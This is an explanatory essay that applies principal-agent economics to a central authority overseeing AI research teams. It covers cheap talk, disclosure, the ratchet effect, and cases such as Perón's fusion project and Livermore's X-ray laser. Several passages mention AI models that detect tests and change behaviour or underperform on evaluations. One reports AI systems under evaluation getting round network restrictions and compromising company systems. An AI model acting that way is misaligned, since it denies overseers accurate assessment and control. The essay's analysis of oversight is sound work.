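# Information asymmetry between a central authority and its expert research teams

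## What does a research team know that its overseer does not?

Information asymmetry is a situation in which one party to a relationship knows something that matters to both parties and the other does not. Economists mostly study it between a principal, the party that sets a goal and depends on someone else to do the work, and an agent, the party that does the work and knows more about it. Patients depend on physicians in this way, and funders of research depend on the scientists they fund. Here the principal is an authority: a central body, governmental or other, that directs or supervises several AI research teams. The agent is the team. (Writers on AI often use "agent" for software that acts on its own. The agents here are groups of people, though they may well use such software.)

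*The Economics of Agency* (Arrow, 1984) divides these problems into two types, hidden action and hidden information. In hidden action, the principal cannot see what the agent does, and the outcome depends partly on the agent and partly on chance. Without chance, the principal could infer the action from the outcome. The usual example is effort, as when a patient who stays ill cannot tell whether the physician was careless. In an AI laboratory, the hidden action might be an undeclared experiment. Researchers could reserve a thousand processors for a week to test the safety of one model, then spend a third of that time training the next one. An overseer who sees only that the processors were busy all week, as planned, would not detect the change.

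Under hidden information, the agent has observed something that the principal has not, so the principal can watch every step the agent takes and still not know whether it was the right one. Arrow's example is the planned economy, where each factory knows what it could produce and the planners do not. The factory has a reason to keep quiet, because planners who learned its true capacity would set a harder target. The equivalent in a laboratory is the capability of its internal models, which staff already use but the laboratory has not released. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators cannot find out independently which internal systems exist, what they can do or how the laboratory uses them. The law is also circular, because a regulator needs facts such as a model's capabilities and the amount of computation used to train it to show that it has jurisdiction,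 but has no power to demand those facts until it has jurisdiction.

A meter on the processors would help with the undeclared experiment and hardly at all with the unreleased model.

Suppose an authority oversees two teams, A and B, which both build large models. In March it orders A to stop developing models that carry out AI research themselves. An order to stop or slow a stated line of work is called a hold, and B is not under one. A's leader replies that the work has ended. It may have ended, or it may be continuing under another project's name. The authority has the reply, A's later reports and A's computing bill, which is as large as before because A has plenty of permitted work.

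### Why a missing result proves so little

Suppose the authority expects a result from one of its research teams by the summer and none arrives. The team may have been unlucky, worked half-heartedly, or found the result and withheld it.

A hypothetical example shows how weak this evidence is. Suppose the authority starts with a 10% suspicion that B is either slacking or concealing, and that it would receive nothing in either case. If the task were routine, so that an honest and diligent team delivered 99 times in 100, a missing delivery would raise the suspicion to about 92%. If the task is research that such a team completes successfully one time in five, a missing delivery raises it only to about 12%. The authority also can't tell slacking from concealment, because it receives nothing either way.

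Holmström (1988), in *Agency Costs and Innovation*, listed the features that make research costly to oversee. Projects are risky and unpredictable, they run for a long time through several stages, they depend heavily on human effort, and each is so unlike the others that comparison helps little. His model puts a figure on what the uncertainty does. A project's payoff is the agent's effort plus a random error with variance σ². The principal cannot see the effort, so it pays the agent a fixed sum plus a share *a* of the payoff. If *r* measures how much the agent dislikes risk and *k* how steeply the cost of effort rises, the best share is

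*a* = 1 / (1 + *rkσ²*).

With *r* and *k* both set to 1, the best share for a fairly predictable task with a variance of 0.25 is 0.8, and the agent puts in 80% of the effort that a fully informed principal would want. For a research project with a variance of 4, the share and the effort both fall to 20%. A larger share would draw out more effort, but it would expose the agent to more risk that nobody controls. Holmström concludes that an overseer of research has to tolerate failure and make up for the weaker rewards by watching the work more closely.

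Money is probably not the main thing at stake for an AI team, and the model is of little help with a team that works too hard at something forbidden. But Holmström also allows for an agent with a direct interest in the project, because taking it on and succeeding at it raise the agent's standing. That fits A rather well, since its researchers may think the work under the hold is the most important of their careers. A team that reports on its own projects is also never in the position of someone who only gives advice, for a flat fee, and who Holmström notes has no reason to slant it.

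### The right to decide and the power to decide

The authority can overrule its teams, but that may not give it control. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) supplied the standard way of thinking about this problem. It distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over what happens and goes to whoever has the information.

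"Formal and Real Authority in Organizations" models a principal and an agent who face several possible projects that look alike at first. Each puts effort into finding out what the projects are worth, and the principal succeeds with probability *E*, the agent with probability *e*. If the principal is informed, it picks the project it likes best. If only the agent is informed, the agent proposes its own favourite and the principal approves it, because a blind choice could turn out much worse. The agent therefore gets its way with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. If an authority is informed about one decision in five and its team about nine in ten, the authority will approve the team's own choice in 72% of decisions, even though it has formal authority over all of them.

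Several ordinary pressures lower *E*. A principal overseeing too many activities has little time for each. Urgent decisions leave no time to investigate, and a principal who waits for the agent's report before investigating may find it too late to do anything but accept it. Aghion and Tirole give the example of outside thesis examiners, who usually pass a thesis if they first become involved when they receive the finished text. An authority over fast-moving AI teams would face all of these pressures.

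Their result on communication is less well known and worse for the authority. Suppose the team holds information that would make the authority's own investigation easier. Let β be the fraction of its best possible benefit that the team can expect when the authority chooses. The team gains from sharing the information only if β is greater than *e*. For a very expert team, *e* is close to 1, so the team does better to withhold the information unless its aims and the authority's nearly coincide.

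Aghion and Tirole point out in a footnote that an uninformed principal does not always have to rubber-stamp the agent's proposal. The rubber stamp follows from assuming that the principal would rather have any relevant project than none. If one of the relevant projects would do real harm, the principal can refuse to approve anything until the agent shows evidence that rules out the harmful one. This is much closer to the position of an AI authority, which can accept a mediocre project but worries about a disastrous one. However, the evidence must be hard information, meaning that the principal can verify it once the agent shares it. If the information is soft, the team can only make a suggestion.

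Aghion and Tirole also warn that close supervision gives a team less reason to look for good projects if the team expects its superiors to overrule it. They contrast this with cases such as embezzlement, where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong and more checking improves behaviour. Checking whether A keeps to its hold is like the embezzlement case, at least if the authority has written the hold clearly enough. But the authority could lose some good ideas by watching which ones B chooses.

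### What disclosure leaves unsolved

Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that full disclosure by the research team solves the authority's problem only while the authority can evaluate what it receives. Rost calls this condition cognitive comparability.

Rost distinguishes six kinds of opacity. Commercial secrecy is the easiest to remove. Any trained reviewer could assess COMPAS, a statistical model that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, but it is protected as a trade secret. A court or legislature could lift that protection. Opacity from volume is harder to remove. The US Food and Drug Administration can review any one of the more than 1,250 AI medical devices it has authorised, but reviewing all of them strains its capacity. A third kind arises when standards bodies turn a legal term such as "fairness" into technical rules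 and lose some of its meaning. Disclosing how they do this restores part of that meaning.

For the remaining three, Rost thinks disclosure fails. Nobody can count AI capabilities the way inspectors count centrifuges, and a test can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. Some models also detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour, so even an examiner with a model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how it behaves) and full training logs may not be able to predict what it will do in use. And where a laboratory writes the standards, runs the tests and interprets the results, no outside overseer exists to receive a disclosure.

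The evidence behind this scheme is thin, as Rost admits. One person rated six arrangements, and the ones that govern the most capable systems also tend to be the weakest institutions, so the sample cannot show whether the systems' capability or the institutions' weakness causes the trouble. But the argument about testing does not depend on the ratings. If A gives the authority its newest model and the authority's staff cannot get it to do AI research, either the model cannot do it or the staff have not found the right way to ask. A's own researchers, who have worked with the model for months, are much better placed to know which.

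Rost also notes, in the authority's favour, that a regulator can order a system's shutdown without understanding how it works inside. The authority can likewise impose a hold without deep understanding, but it needs understanding to know when to impose one and to judge whether the team's explanations afterwards make sense.

The team may not understand what it has seen. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that between May and July 2026 AI systems under evaluation at OpenAI got round network restrictions and compromised parts of the company's systems and those of another firm, Hugging Face. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood what it meant only after an audit in July. An authority that relied on reports from these engineers, who worked inside the laboratory with full access, would have found out even later.

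### Who oversees AI teams now

No government-led project with several frontier AI teams exists. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how one might run in the United States. It notes that the technical teams would be the first to know of any new danger, and someone would then have to tell the leadership. The Genesis Mission, which the US government launched in November 2025 and compares to the Manhattan Project, sounds the most similar, but its purpose is to use AI in science rather than to build a more powerful general model. *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), an account of the programme on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, describes 278 projects that apply AI to fields such as nuclear energy and new materials.

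The authority therefore has only partial counterparts. A laboratory's leadership can hire and fire its own teams and cut off their computing. Outside evaluators examine laboratories, a few of which have promised them the same access as an employee. Governments oversee the laboratories, mostly at a distance. Six American companies signed a White House accord of voluntary commitments on AI safety on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). A news report carried in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the accord as nonbinding. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews. The authority over A and B is stronger because it can order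 a hold, which the accord gives Washington no formal authority to do.

These relationships also form chains. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe society relying on governments, governments on laboratories, and boards on executives, and say that the better-informed party at each link is often under more pressure to proceed than to pause. They add that a supervisor who depends on a laboratory for access and expertise becomes another link. If A's researchers mislead A's leader, the leader misinforms the authority in good faith, and the authority then misinforms the minister. Both the leader and the authority have now vouched for the claim, and both are relying on the same researchers. Aghion and Tirole saw the same pattern in companies, where shareholders have little control over the board, executives may dominate it, and those executives often approve whatever the divisions propose.

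### Four ways to use the advantage

Three of the main ways a team can exploit what it knows are sandbagging, overclaiming and selective reporting. A team sandbags when it shows or reports less ability or progress than it has, as A would if it described its internal model as a modest coding assistant. A team overclaims when it reports more progress than it has made, as B might when the authority is about to divide next year's computing budget. A team reports selectively when, for example, it runs twenty tests, submits the twelve that suit it and doesn't mention the rest. Every statement in such a report may be true, so checking it against the facts would find no error.

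Forbidden work is a hidden action, while the other three are ways of handling hidden information. A continues work that the authority told it to stop. It then has results it cannot explain, so it will probably also have to sandbag or report selectively, if only to keep the authority from asking where the progress came from.

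## How much can an overseer learn from a team's own reports?

The easiest way for an authority to find out what a team knows is to ask, but the team can guess how the authority will use the answer. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) sets out the standard model of this problem. Economists call such reports cheap talk because they cost nothing to send, can't be verified and aren't binding. Much of what an AI team tells its overseer is cheap talk. For example, "We could safely go twice as fast" is an expert opinion that an outsider has no way to check.

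*The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000) works through the simplest version with a financial adviser and a client, and the model carries over easily to research. Suppose the authority has to set the pace of B's work. The fastest safe pace, *x*, is between 0 (a standstill) and 1 (as fast as B can go). B knows *x*, while the authority knows only that every value is equally likely. B sends a report, and the authority then chooses a pace *a*. Going too slowly wastes good research and going too fast is dangerous. For now, assume that errors of the same size in either direction are equally bad, so the authority's loss is (*a* − *x*)². B wants a pace higher than the safe one by an amount *b*, so its loss is (*a* − *x* − *b*)². Both sides know *b*.

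### Why the authority cannot trust an exact figure

Let *b* be 0.1, and suppose the authority believes whatever B reports. If the safe pace is 0.5, an honest report gets B a pace of 0.5 and a loss of 0.01. A report of 0.6 gets B the pace it wants, so B reports 0.6. The authority could learn to subtract 0.1 from every report, but B would then report 0.7.

A vaguer report can be honest, because a lie would then move the pace further than B wants. Suppose B says only "slow", meaning that the safe pace is below 0.3, or "fast", meaning that it is above 0.3. The authority minimises its expected squared loss by choosing the middle of the reported range, so it sets a pace of 0.15 after "slow" and 0.65 after "fast". If the safe pace is 0.25, B wants 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so B truthfully says "slow". If the safe pace is 0.35, B wants 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, so B truthfully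 says "fast".

The split has to be at 0.3. A team exactly on the boundary must find the two messages equally good, so its favourite pace must be halfway between the two paces on offer. This requires the upper range to be 4*b* wider than the lower one. Here the difference is 0.4 and the two ranges together cover the whole scale, so their widths are 0.3 and 0.7. With more than two messages, each range is again 4*b* wider than the one below it, so *n* messages fit on the scale only if 2*n*(*n* − 1)*b* is less than 1. At *b* = 0.1, at most two messages fit.

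At *b* = 0.1, the authority's expected loss with the two messages is 0.031. With no report, it would choose 0.5 every time and have an expected loss of 0.083, so the messages remove a little under two thirds of the loss. The authority should take from B's report only whether B is saying "slow" or "fast", however long or detailed the report is. Once *b* reaches 0.25, B can no longer credibly send even two different messages, and its reports convey nothing.

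These are also the best results that talk alone can achieve. There is always another equilibrium (a situation in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone) in which the authority ignores every report and B therefore has no reason to choose its words carefully. Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Lecture 4* of a graduate course at MIT why economists usually assume the most informative equilibrium instead. B leans towards speed, so the authority should believe B if it admits that the safe pace is the lowest possible. The equilibrium with the most messages is the only one in which B would gain nothing from that admission. The original theorem was correct, but its proof contained errors, which Kono and Kandori (2021) repaired in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*.

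The unequal widths matter a good deal for an overseer. "Slow" narrows the safe pace to a range of 0.3, and "fast" only to a range of 0.7. After a cautionary report the authority can exceed the safe pace by 0.15 at most, but after a permissive one it can exceed it by 0.35. So when a team that wants to go faster asks for a slower pace, the authority can take the request nearly at face value, whereas the same team's assurance that all is well is compatible with almost anything. (A team that wanted to go slower than the authority would produce the mirror image, and which way a team leans depends on its incentives.)

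B loses from the vagueness too. Its expected loss is the authority's loss plus *b*², or about 0.041. If the authority could see the safe pace directly, B's expected loss would be only 0.01. So before B knows what it will find, it has a reason to want an overseer who can check its claims, though that reason may disappear once the results are in.

Ottaviani also considers an official who may be naive and follow B's report to the letter. If B thinks this is possible, there is an equilibrium in which B reports an exact but inflated figure. With an even chance of a naive official, the inflation is 0.2. A shrewd official can subtract this to learn the truth, while a naive one goes 0.2 too fast. I don't expect an authority to manage this subtraction in practice, since it needs to know both B's bias and how likely B thinks its officials are to be naive.

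### Letting the team decide

The authority could also stop asking and let B set its own pace. B would choose *x* + *b* every time, giving the authority a loss of *b*², or 0.01 in the example, which is a third of the loss from listening. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) compared the two approaches more generally and found that a principal does better to delegate than to listen unless the conflict of interest is large. Delegation adds a small, constant error, but it uses everything the team knows, most of which is lost when the authority listens to reports instead.

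| Team's bias *b* | Messages that fit | Loss from listening | Loss from delegating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.0004 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.27 | 1 (no information) | 0.083 | 0.073 |
| 0.35 | 1 (no information) | 0.083 | 0.123 |

The authority does better by delegating until *b* is about 0.29. When *b* is between 0.25 and 0.29, the two sides disagree so much that B cannot tell the authority anything useful, but the authority still does better by letting B choose than by guessing.

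The authority can do slightly better by setting a ceiling. Ottaviani, following work by Holmström, gives the best rule for the authority, which is to let the team choose any pace up to 1 − *b*. With a ceiling of 0.9, the loss falls from 0.01 to about 0.0087. The improvement is small because the ceiling only affects a team whose safe pace is already near the top.

Delegation works only if the authority doesn't overrule B's choice. Once B has picked a pace of 0.6, the authority can infer that the safe pace is 0.5 and will want to cut B back. If B expects the cut, it will ask for more, and the two are back to cheap talk. An authority that can order a hold at any time may find it hard to promise that it won't. Dessein found that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off than full delegation, unless the conflict is extreme. Mylovanov (2004) is more favourable to vetoes, proving that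 a principal can use one to achieve any outcome compatible with the agent's incentives, provided it can choose the outcome that follows a veto. For an AI authority, this would mean setting in advance the pace B must keep to if its proposal is rejected.

Some decisions are yes or no, such as whether to let a training run go ahead. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject*, model such decisions and find that an uninformed principal gets the same outcome from listening to the agent's recommendation as from delegating the decision to the agent. The agent recommends its weaker projects along with enough good ones that it still makes sense for the principal to accept. As the agent's bias grows, more bad projects get through.

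The arrangement also affects what the team tries to find out. In Pei's (2015) *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, gathering information is costly, so a sender doesn't gather detail it would withhold. If B will only ever say "slow" or "fast", it has no reason to measure more finely, and an authority that later seized its files would find nothing more precise. Deimen and Szalay (2017) use this kind of reasoning to identify cases where an authority does better by listening to an expert than by delegating the decision. An expert with the right to decide studies only what matters for its own favourite choice. An expert who has to persuade someone may study what is useful to both, because the listener discounts advice based on anything else. So a team that sets its own pace might study mainly how to go faster, while a team that has to convince the authority would have some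 reason to study safety.

An authority with its own sources may learn less from its team's reports. In *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, Moreno de Barreda (2010) models a listener who has an independent but imperfect signal and shows that the expert's reports can become less informative as a result.

### When a mistake is irreversible

Squared loss suits errors that are about equally bad in both directions and that the authority can correct later, but not a pace at which B might build something that nobody can contain. The case for delegation depends heavily on assuming squared loss, because a team that sets its own pace always exceeds the safe pace by a small amount, which is reassuring only if small excesses do little harm.

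To quantify this in the model, suppose going too fast is *k* times as bad for the authority as going too slowly by the same amount, while B considers the two errors equally bad. The authority now responds to each message with a pace below the middle of the range that message covers, a fraction 1/(1 + √*k*) of the way up. B still wants 0.1 more than the safe pace, so the split between "slow" and "fast" moves down to 1/(1 + √*k*) − 0.2. If going too fast is nine times as bad, the split falls from 0.3 to 0.05, and "fast" covers nearly everything. If it is sixteen times as bad, the split reaches zero, so B's reports carry no information and the authority sets a pace of 0.2 whatever they contain.

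Delegation stays useful a little longer as *k* rises. Its loss is 0.01*k*, which is lower than the loss from a cautious guess until *k* is about 23. Above that, the authority should neither listen to B nor let it decide. At *k* = 100, delegating gives a loss of 1.0, while holding B to a pace of 0.09 without any information gives a loss of about 0.28.

I think the fall in what B can communicate is the more worrying result. The more an authority fears a disaster, the more strongly it reacts to any hint of danger, and the more B gains by not giving one. With only B's unsupported word to go on, an authority that would tolerate no excess at all could learn nothing and would have to stop the work. Most of the scale would then be wasted, since the safe pace is above 0.09 about nine times in ten.

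### Evidence the authority can check

Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that most theories of communication fall into two groups. In cheap talk, the sender can say anything. In the other group, which began with papers by Grossman and by Milgrom in 1981, the sender can withhold information but cannot lie about it. This is the hard information that Aghion and Tirole had in mind. For an AI team, it might be the record of a test that the authority can rerun. Kartik models the case in between, where lying is possible but costly.

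*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) describes a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot falsify them. It gives a regulated firm facing its regulator as another example. If showing the data costs nothing and the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back, the buyer should assume the worst about whatever is missing, so the salesman does best to show everything.

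Economists call this argument unraveling. Suppose A has tested whether its newest model can carry out AI research by itself. The test gives a score from 0 (harmless) to 100 (very dangerous), with every score equally likely, and the authority knows that A has run it. A wants the authority to think the score is low. If the authority treated silence as an average score of 50, A would show any score below 50 to avoid being taken for average. Silence would then mean a score between 50 and 100, or 75 on average, so A would also show anything below 75. The authority would raise its estimate again, to about 88, and A would show anything below that. This continues until A would show any score below 100 and the authority reads silence as 100, so the authority learns the score without an inspection.

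Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers often withhold even information whose release would not harm the company's business, such as earnings forecasts. His reply to the unraveling argument was that investors may not know whether the manager has the information. A manager can prove that a forecast exists by showing it, but has no comparable way to prove that none exists. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, analyse the same uncertainty, in which silence could come from ignorance or from bad news, and managers disclose only part of what they know.

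### A test that may never have happened

For A's model, this means the authority does not know whether A has run the test. Suppose the authority thinks there is a three in four chance that A has run it, and suppose A can show a score but cannot prove that it has none. Unraveling now stops at 67, so A shows any score below that and hides any score above it. If A stays silent, it is equally likely that A has never run the test and that A is hiding a score of 67 or more. The average score across these two cases is 67, so A does equally well by showing or hiding a score of exactly 67.

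The scores that A conceals are the ones the authority most needs to see. If the authority orders a hold only when it expects a score of at least 80, a team that reports no score keeps working. In 15% of all cases, the team has a score above 80, doesn't report it, and keeps working.

Greater confidence that the test took place helps the authority, but only slowly. If the authority is 99% sure that A has run the test, A still hides any score above about 91. At that level of confidence, nine in ten silent teams are concealing a result, so the authority would be right to order a hold based on silence alone, although one in ten of those holds would stop a team that had no result to conceal.

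So far, A either has a score or doesn't. In practice, a team can also choose which test to run, and *Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) studies what happens when it chooses in secret. In an example adapted from the paper's main one, the authority thinks there is a 25% chance that a model is safe, and A can obtain a certificate by producing any evidence that puts the chance at 50% or more. The authority would like to treat the certificate as strong evidence, say an 80% chance of safety. But a test that strict would produce a certificate only about 31% of the time, while a test that only just reaches 50% would produce one half the time. The authority can't tell the two certificates apart, so A runs the easier test, and the authority should take the certificate to mean only a 50% chance of safety.

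In Escudé's model, the overseer learns the most by accepting only conclusive proof of good news and treating anything weaker as an unsupported claim. A team that wants credit then has to find out the whole truth. The rule would be attractive to an AI authority if tests could prove a model safe. Rost argued that they can't, in which case A might never have anything the authority would accept.

An authority can learn more from a team's silence if it requires the team to run the test. If every team must test every model above a certain size by a certain date, a team that reports nothing can no longer suggest that it hasn't run the test, and the authority has reason to suspect a bad result. Requiring teams to report results without requiring them to run tests might do harm. A team that expected a bad score would have a good reason not to run the test, and could then truthfully say that it had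 nothing to report.

The duty should also specify, at least in outline, which test A runs. Otherwise A can meet the duty by running the easiest test available, as in Escudé's example.

A log deals with selective reporting, such as running a test many times and submitting only the best result. Suppose a dangerous model gives a reassuring result 20% of the time by chance. If the team could run the test ten times and choose which result to submit, and the runs were independent, it would have a reassuring result to submit 89% of the time. If the team must record each run before it starts, in a log it cannot later edit, the authority sees any reassuring result alongside all the others.

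Requiring A to run and log tests doesn't make A try hard. A's staff could question the model with little effort, accurately record a low score, and still comply. They could also test a different copy of the model on processors the authority doesn't know about. The authority would at least learn from a log which model A claims to have tested, on which day and with which questions, and someone else could try to reproduce those claims.

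The unraveling argument also requires the authority to act on silence. If A leaves a log entry empty and gets only a polite reminder and another month to reply, A loses very little, however suspicious the authority has become.

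## When does a team hide progress, and when does it exaggerate?

Crawford and Sobel took the team's bias as given, but in practice an authority creates much of it by how it responds to reports. Suppose B's researchers find a method that halves the cost of training a model. If they expect the authority to give next year's processors to whichever team is doing best, they have a reason to announce the method early and exaggerate its benefits. They have a reason to keep quiet for a while if they expect the authority to double their workload or place a hold on the cheaper models.

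An overseer can guess which way a report is slanted by asking what will happen as a result of it. Teams tend to exaggerate when a good report brings money or keeps the project going, and to hide progress when progress would bring restrictions or higher targets. Most teams report to more than one audience, so a team can do both at once. An AI team might tell the officials who fund it that its model does the work of a junior researcher, and tell those who might stop the project that the model needs constant supervision.

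### The ratchet effect

Arrow's factory hid its capacity for fear of a harder target. Soviet managers had good reason for the same fear, because planners based each year's target partly on the previous year's output. A manager who beat the plan earned a bonus but then faced a higher plan, so it made sense to beat it only by a little. Economists call this the ratchet effect, after the toothed wheel that turns in only one direction.

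In *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, Weitzman (1980) modelled a firm that weighs a reward now against a harder target later. Suppose the firm earns a bonus *b* for each unit above its target, the target rises each year by a share *λ* of the overshoot, and the firm discounts future money at an annual rate *r*. Suppose also that the firm makes one extra unit this year and leaves its later output unchanged.

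It gains *b* at once. Next year's target is higher by *λ*, which costs the firm *bλ*. That higher target also makes next year's overshoot smaller, so the target rises less the year after, and the remaining effect of the extra unit is *λ*(1 − *λ*). The year after that it is *λ*(1 − *λ*)², and so on. Discounted to the present, these losses add up to

*bλ*/(1 + *r*) + *bλ*(1 − *λ*)/(1 + *r*)² + *bλ*(1 − *λ*)²/(1 + *r*)³ + … = *bλ*/(*r* + *λ*).

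Subtracting the discounted future losses from *b* leaves *b* · *r*/(*r* + *λ*). With *r* = 0.1 and *λ* = 0.5, the remaining incentive is only a sixth of the bonus. If the bonus is 600 rubles, the firm loses 300 the next year, then 150, then 75, and eventually gives back all 600. It gains only from having the money early, which is worth 100 rubles.

A firm with a free extra unit would still report it for a sixth of the bonus. The formula therefore explains why managers limit their effort, but hiding output requires something more, such as a target that rises and never falls. Suppose a firm that normally just meets its plan has a lucky year and produces one unit above target. Its target then rises by half a unit, and it misses the plan by that amount every year afterward. If each missed unit costs as much as an extra one earns, the losses have a present value of 5*b*, against a gain of *b*,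 so the firm should hide the extra unit.

Research results often depend on luck in this way. A team that finds something remarkable in March may not know whether it can do so again by June, and would be wise to save part of the result for a bad quarter. Frequent reviews make the problem worse. At the same 10% a year, if the authority raises the target each quarter by half of that quarter's overshoot, the team is left with less than 5% of its bonus.

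The planner can promise to raise targets more slowly. If *λ* is 0.1, half the bonus remains. But once the planner has seen what the firm can do, it has a strong incentive to break the promise. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, studied a planner who revises the incentive scheme after observing the firm's performance. A firm that foresees the revision knows that good performance reveals what it can do, so it will be cautious about performing well.

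The evidence from ordinary companies is mixed. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, found substantial ratchet effects in an experiment without labour market competition, and almost none once they introduced it. *The Ratchet Effect*, an analysis of nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019, confirmed that companies raise targets after a good year. Yet managers said the new targets were easier to reach than the old ones, the opposite of what the theory predicts. This pattern was stronger where managers had more private information and where long-term commitments were more credible.

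A company can promise to share the benefits of a good year with a sales manager, but an AI authority can't sensibly promise to ignore news that a team's models have become dangerous.

### Testing just hard enough

A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers a report, a safeguard or a halt once a model reaches it. Like the ratchet effect, it can penalize a team for making progress, but the whole penalty comes at a single point. The team loses nothing by making progress below the threshold, but it may lose the project when it takes the last small step across.

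The team also has considerable influence over the score. The score depends on the testers' effort as well as the model, because a model does better with suitable tools, more time, more attempts and people who know how to question it. Suppose a score of 50% triggers the hold, and A's model has a 10% chance of solving any given task at each attempt. If A allows one attempt per task, the model scores about 10%. If A allows ten independent attempts and counts a task as solved when any of them succeeds, the same model scores about 65%. Both scores are accurate, but only the higher one triggers the hold.

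The authority can't tell from a low score whether the model is weak or the test was. Suppose it starts with a 30% suspicion that A's model is over the threshold. A thorough test would miss such a model one time in ten, so a score below the threshold would lower the suspicion to about 4%. A half-hearted test would miss it nine times in ten, so the same score would lower it only to about 28%. Models themselves can also underperform on tests, so even a diligent team may report too low a score.

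Testing can be weak without anyone conspiring to weaken it. Researchers will look for a mistake in the test when a score is alarming but probably won't when it is reassuring, and they can easily defend either decision.

A team is most tempted to hide progress when its model is close to the threshold. If the model is far below the threshold, a better test won't change the result, and if it is far above, even a poor test may show it. An authority that oversaw hundreds of models could look for a suspicious number of scores just under the threshold. With two teams and a few large models a year, it would see too few scores to notice a pattern.

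The authority could, however, compare A's effort on different occasions. When A wants a high score, for a product launch or a budget request, it gives the model good tools and many attempts. The authority could require the threshold test to use at least the same tools, time and number of attempts. A team could still escape detection by no longer showing off its best models at all, but it would then have a weaker case for funding.

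### A fusion reactor on an island

Exaggeration is much better documented than concealment, partly because it is easier to discover. A team can hide a breakthrough indefinitely, but if it claims one, it eventually has to produce something. The historical record therefore probably overstates how common exaggeration is compared with concealment.

Green and Taylor's *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress* (2016) cites a 2006 survey in which 86% of software practitioners had come across false reports at work, most often in estimates and status reports. Developers at the bottom of the hierarchy usually knew about the lying, often when their managers did not.

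In Argentina the principal was President Juan Perón. Ronald Richter, an Austrian-born physicist, met him in August 1948 and offered him controlled nuclear fusion, which no country had achieved and which would provide nearly unlimited energy. Perón gave him a laboratory on Huemul Island, in a lake in Patagonia, with soldiers to build and guard it. The usual estimate of the cost is a little over 60 million pesos.

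Richter told Perón that he had produced controlled fusion on 16 February 1951. Perón announced it to the world on 24 March and said that Argentina would one day sell energy in containers the size of milk bottles. Foreign physicists were sceptical, but Richter published nothing they could check. Perón had few people to ask, because many Argentine physicists were on bad terms with the government. After the announcement, his own reputation also depended on whether Richter's claim was true.

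The officials responsible for the project grew suspicious during 1952, and in September Perón sent a commission to the island. Its best-known member was José Antonio Balseiro, a physicist the government had called back from Manchester. When Richter demonstrated his reactor, the commission found no sign of nuclear radiation. Balseiro pointed out that fusion needs temperatures of millions of degrees, far above anything Richter's electric arc could reach. Two other physicists reviewed the reports and Richter's reply and agreed with the commission. The government closed the site in November.

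The commission needed only a few days on the island to see that a claim Perón had believed for a year and a half was false. Richter may well have believed it too, but that would have made little difference to Perón, who funded Richter's work without having anyone else check his claims.

### The X-ray laser

At Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory in California, someone between the researchers and the government did object. In the 1980s the laboratory's scientists were trying to build an X-ray laser, powered by a nuclear explosion, to destroy Soviet missiles in flight. Each underground test cost tens of millions of dollars, and the work became far more valuable to the laboratory after President Reagan announced his missile defence programme in March 1983.

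Roy Woodruff ran weapons work at Livermore, including the laser. Edward Teller, the laboratory's co-founder and most famous physicist, had no formal responsibility for it but could write to anyone in Washington. On 22 December 1983, after an encouraging test, Teller told Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, that the laser was entering its engineering phase. Woodruff thought this was badly wrong, since the scientists still had basic physics to settle. He drafted a correction, but the laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, refused to let him send it.

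A year later Teller wrote to Paul Nitze, a senior arms control negotiator, about a more advanced version. He suggested that a single device the size of an executive desk might be able to shoot down the whole Soviet land-based missile force. Woodruff again objected, but he still failed to get his correction to Washington. He resigned from his post in October 1985.

Physicists at Los Alamos, the rival weapons laboratory, also argued that Livermore's detectors overstated the beam's brightness because mirrors inside them gave off their own light. Later tests with better instruments confirmed this. The public learned of Woodruff's objections only in 1987, when papers from his formal complaint about his treatment came out. The government eventually abandoned the laser without producing a weapon.

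Washington's problem was therefore different from Perón's. Livermore had an accurate assessment, written by the person whose job was to make it, but the laboratory's director, Batzel, decided who could send it on. He also had to protect the laboratory's budget, which the optimistic letters helped and corrections would have hurt. Any authority that hears only from a team's leadership can be misled in this way, however honest the team's scientists are.

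### Steam-powered aircraft

Soviet officials spent most of the 1930s paying for the development of a steam-powered aircraft engine. The idea was plausible at the time because piston engines were nearing their limits, steam turbines already drove ships, and nobody yet knew that the jet engine would prevail. In *The Political Economy of a Soviet Military R&D Failure*, Harrison (2003) used the archives of the Soviet defence industry and the Red Army to trace 11 major steam projects between 1932 and 1939. They had cost 20 million rubles by the end of 1937, and in every year until 1938 there were at least as many steam projects under way as jet and rocket projects.

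The designers told their ministries that they could make a steam turbine light enough to fly. A typical Soviet design was meant to weigh about 1 kilogram per horsepower, while the best piston engines were approaching 0.6 to 0.7. The condenser, which turned the steam back into water, took up so much room that a heavy bomber with a turbine would have had little space left for fuel, crew or bombs.

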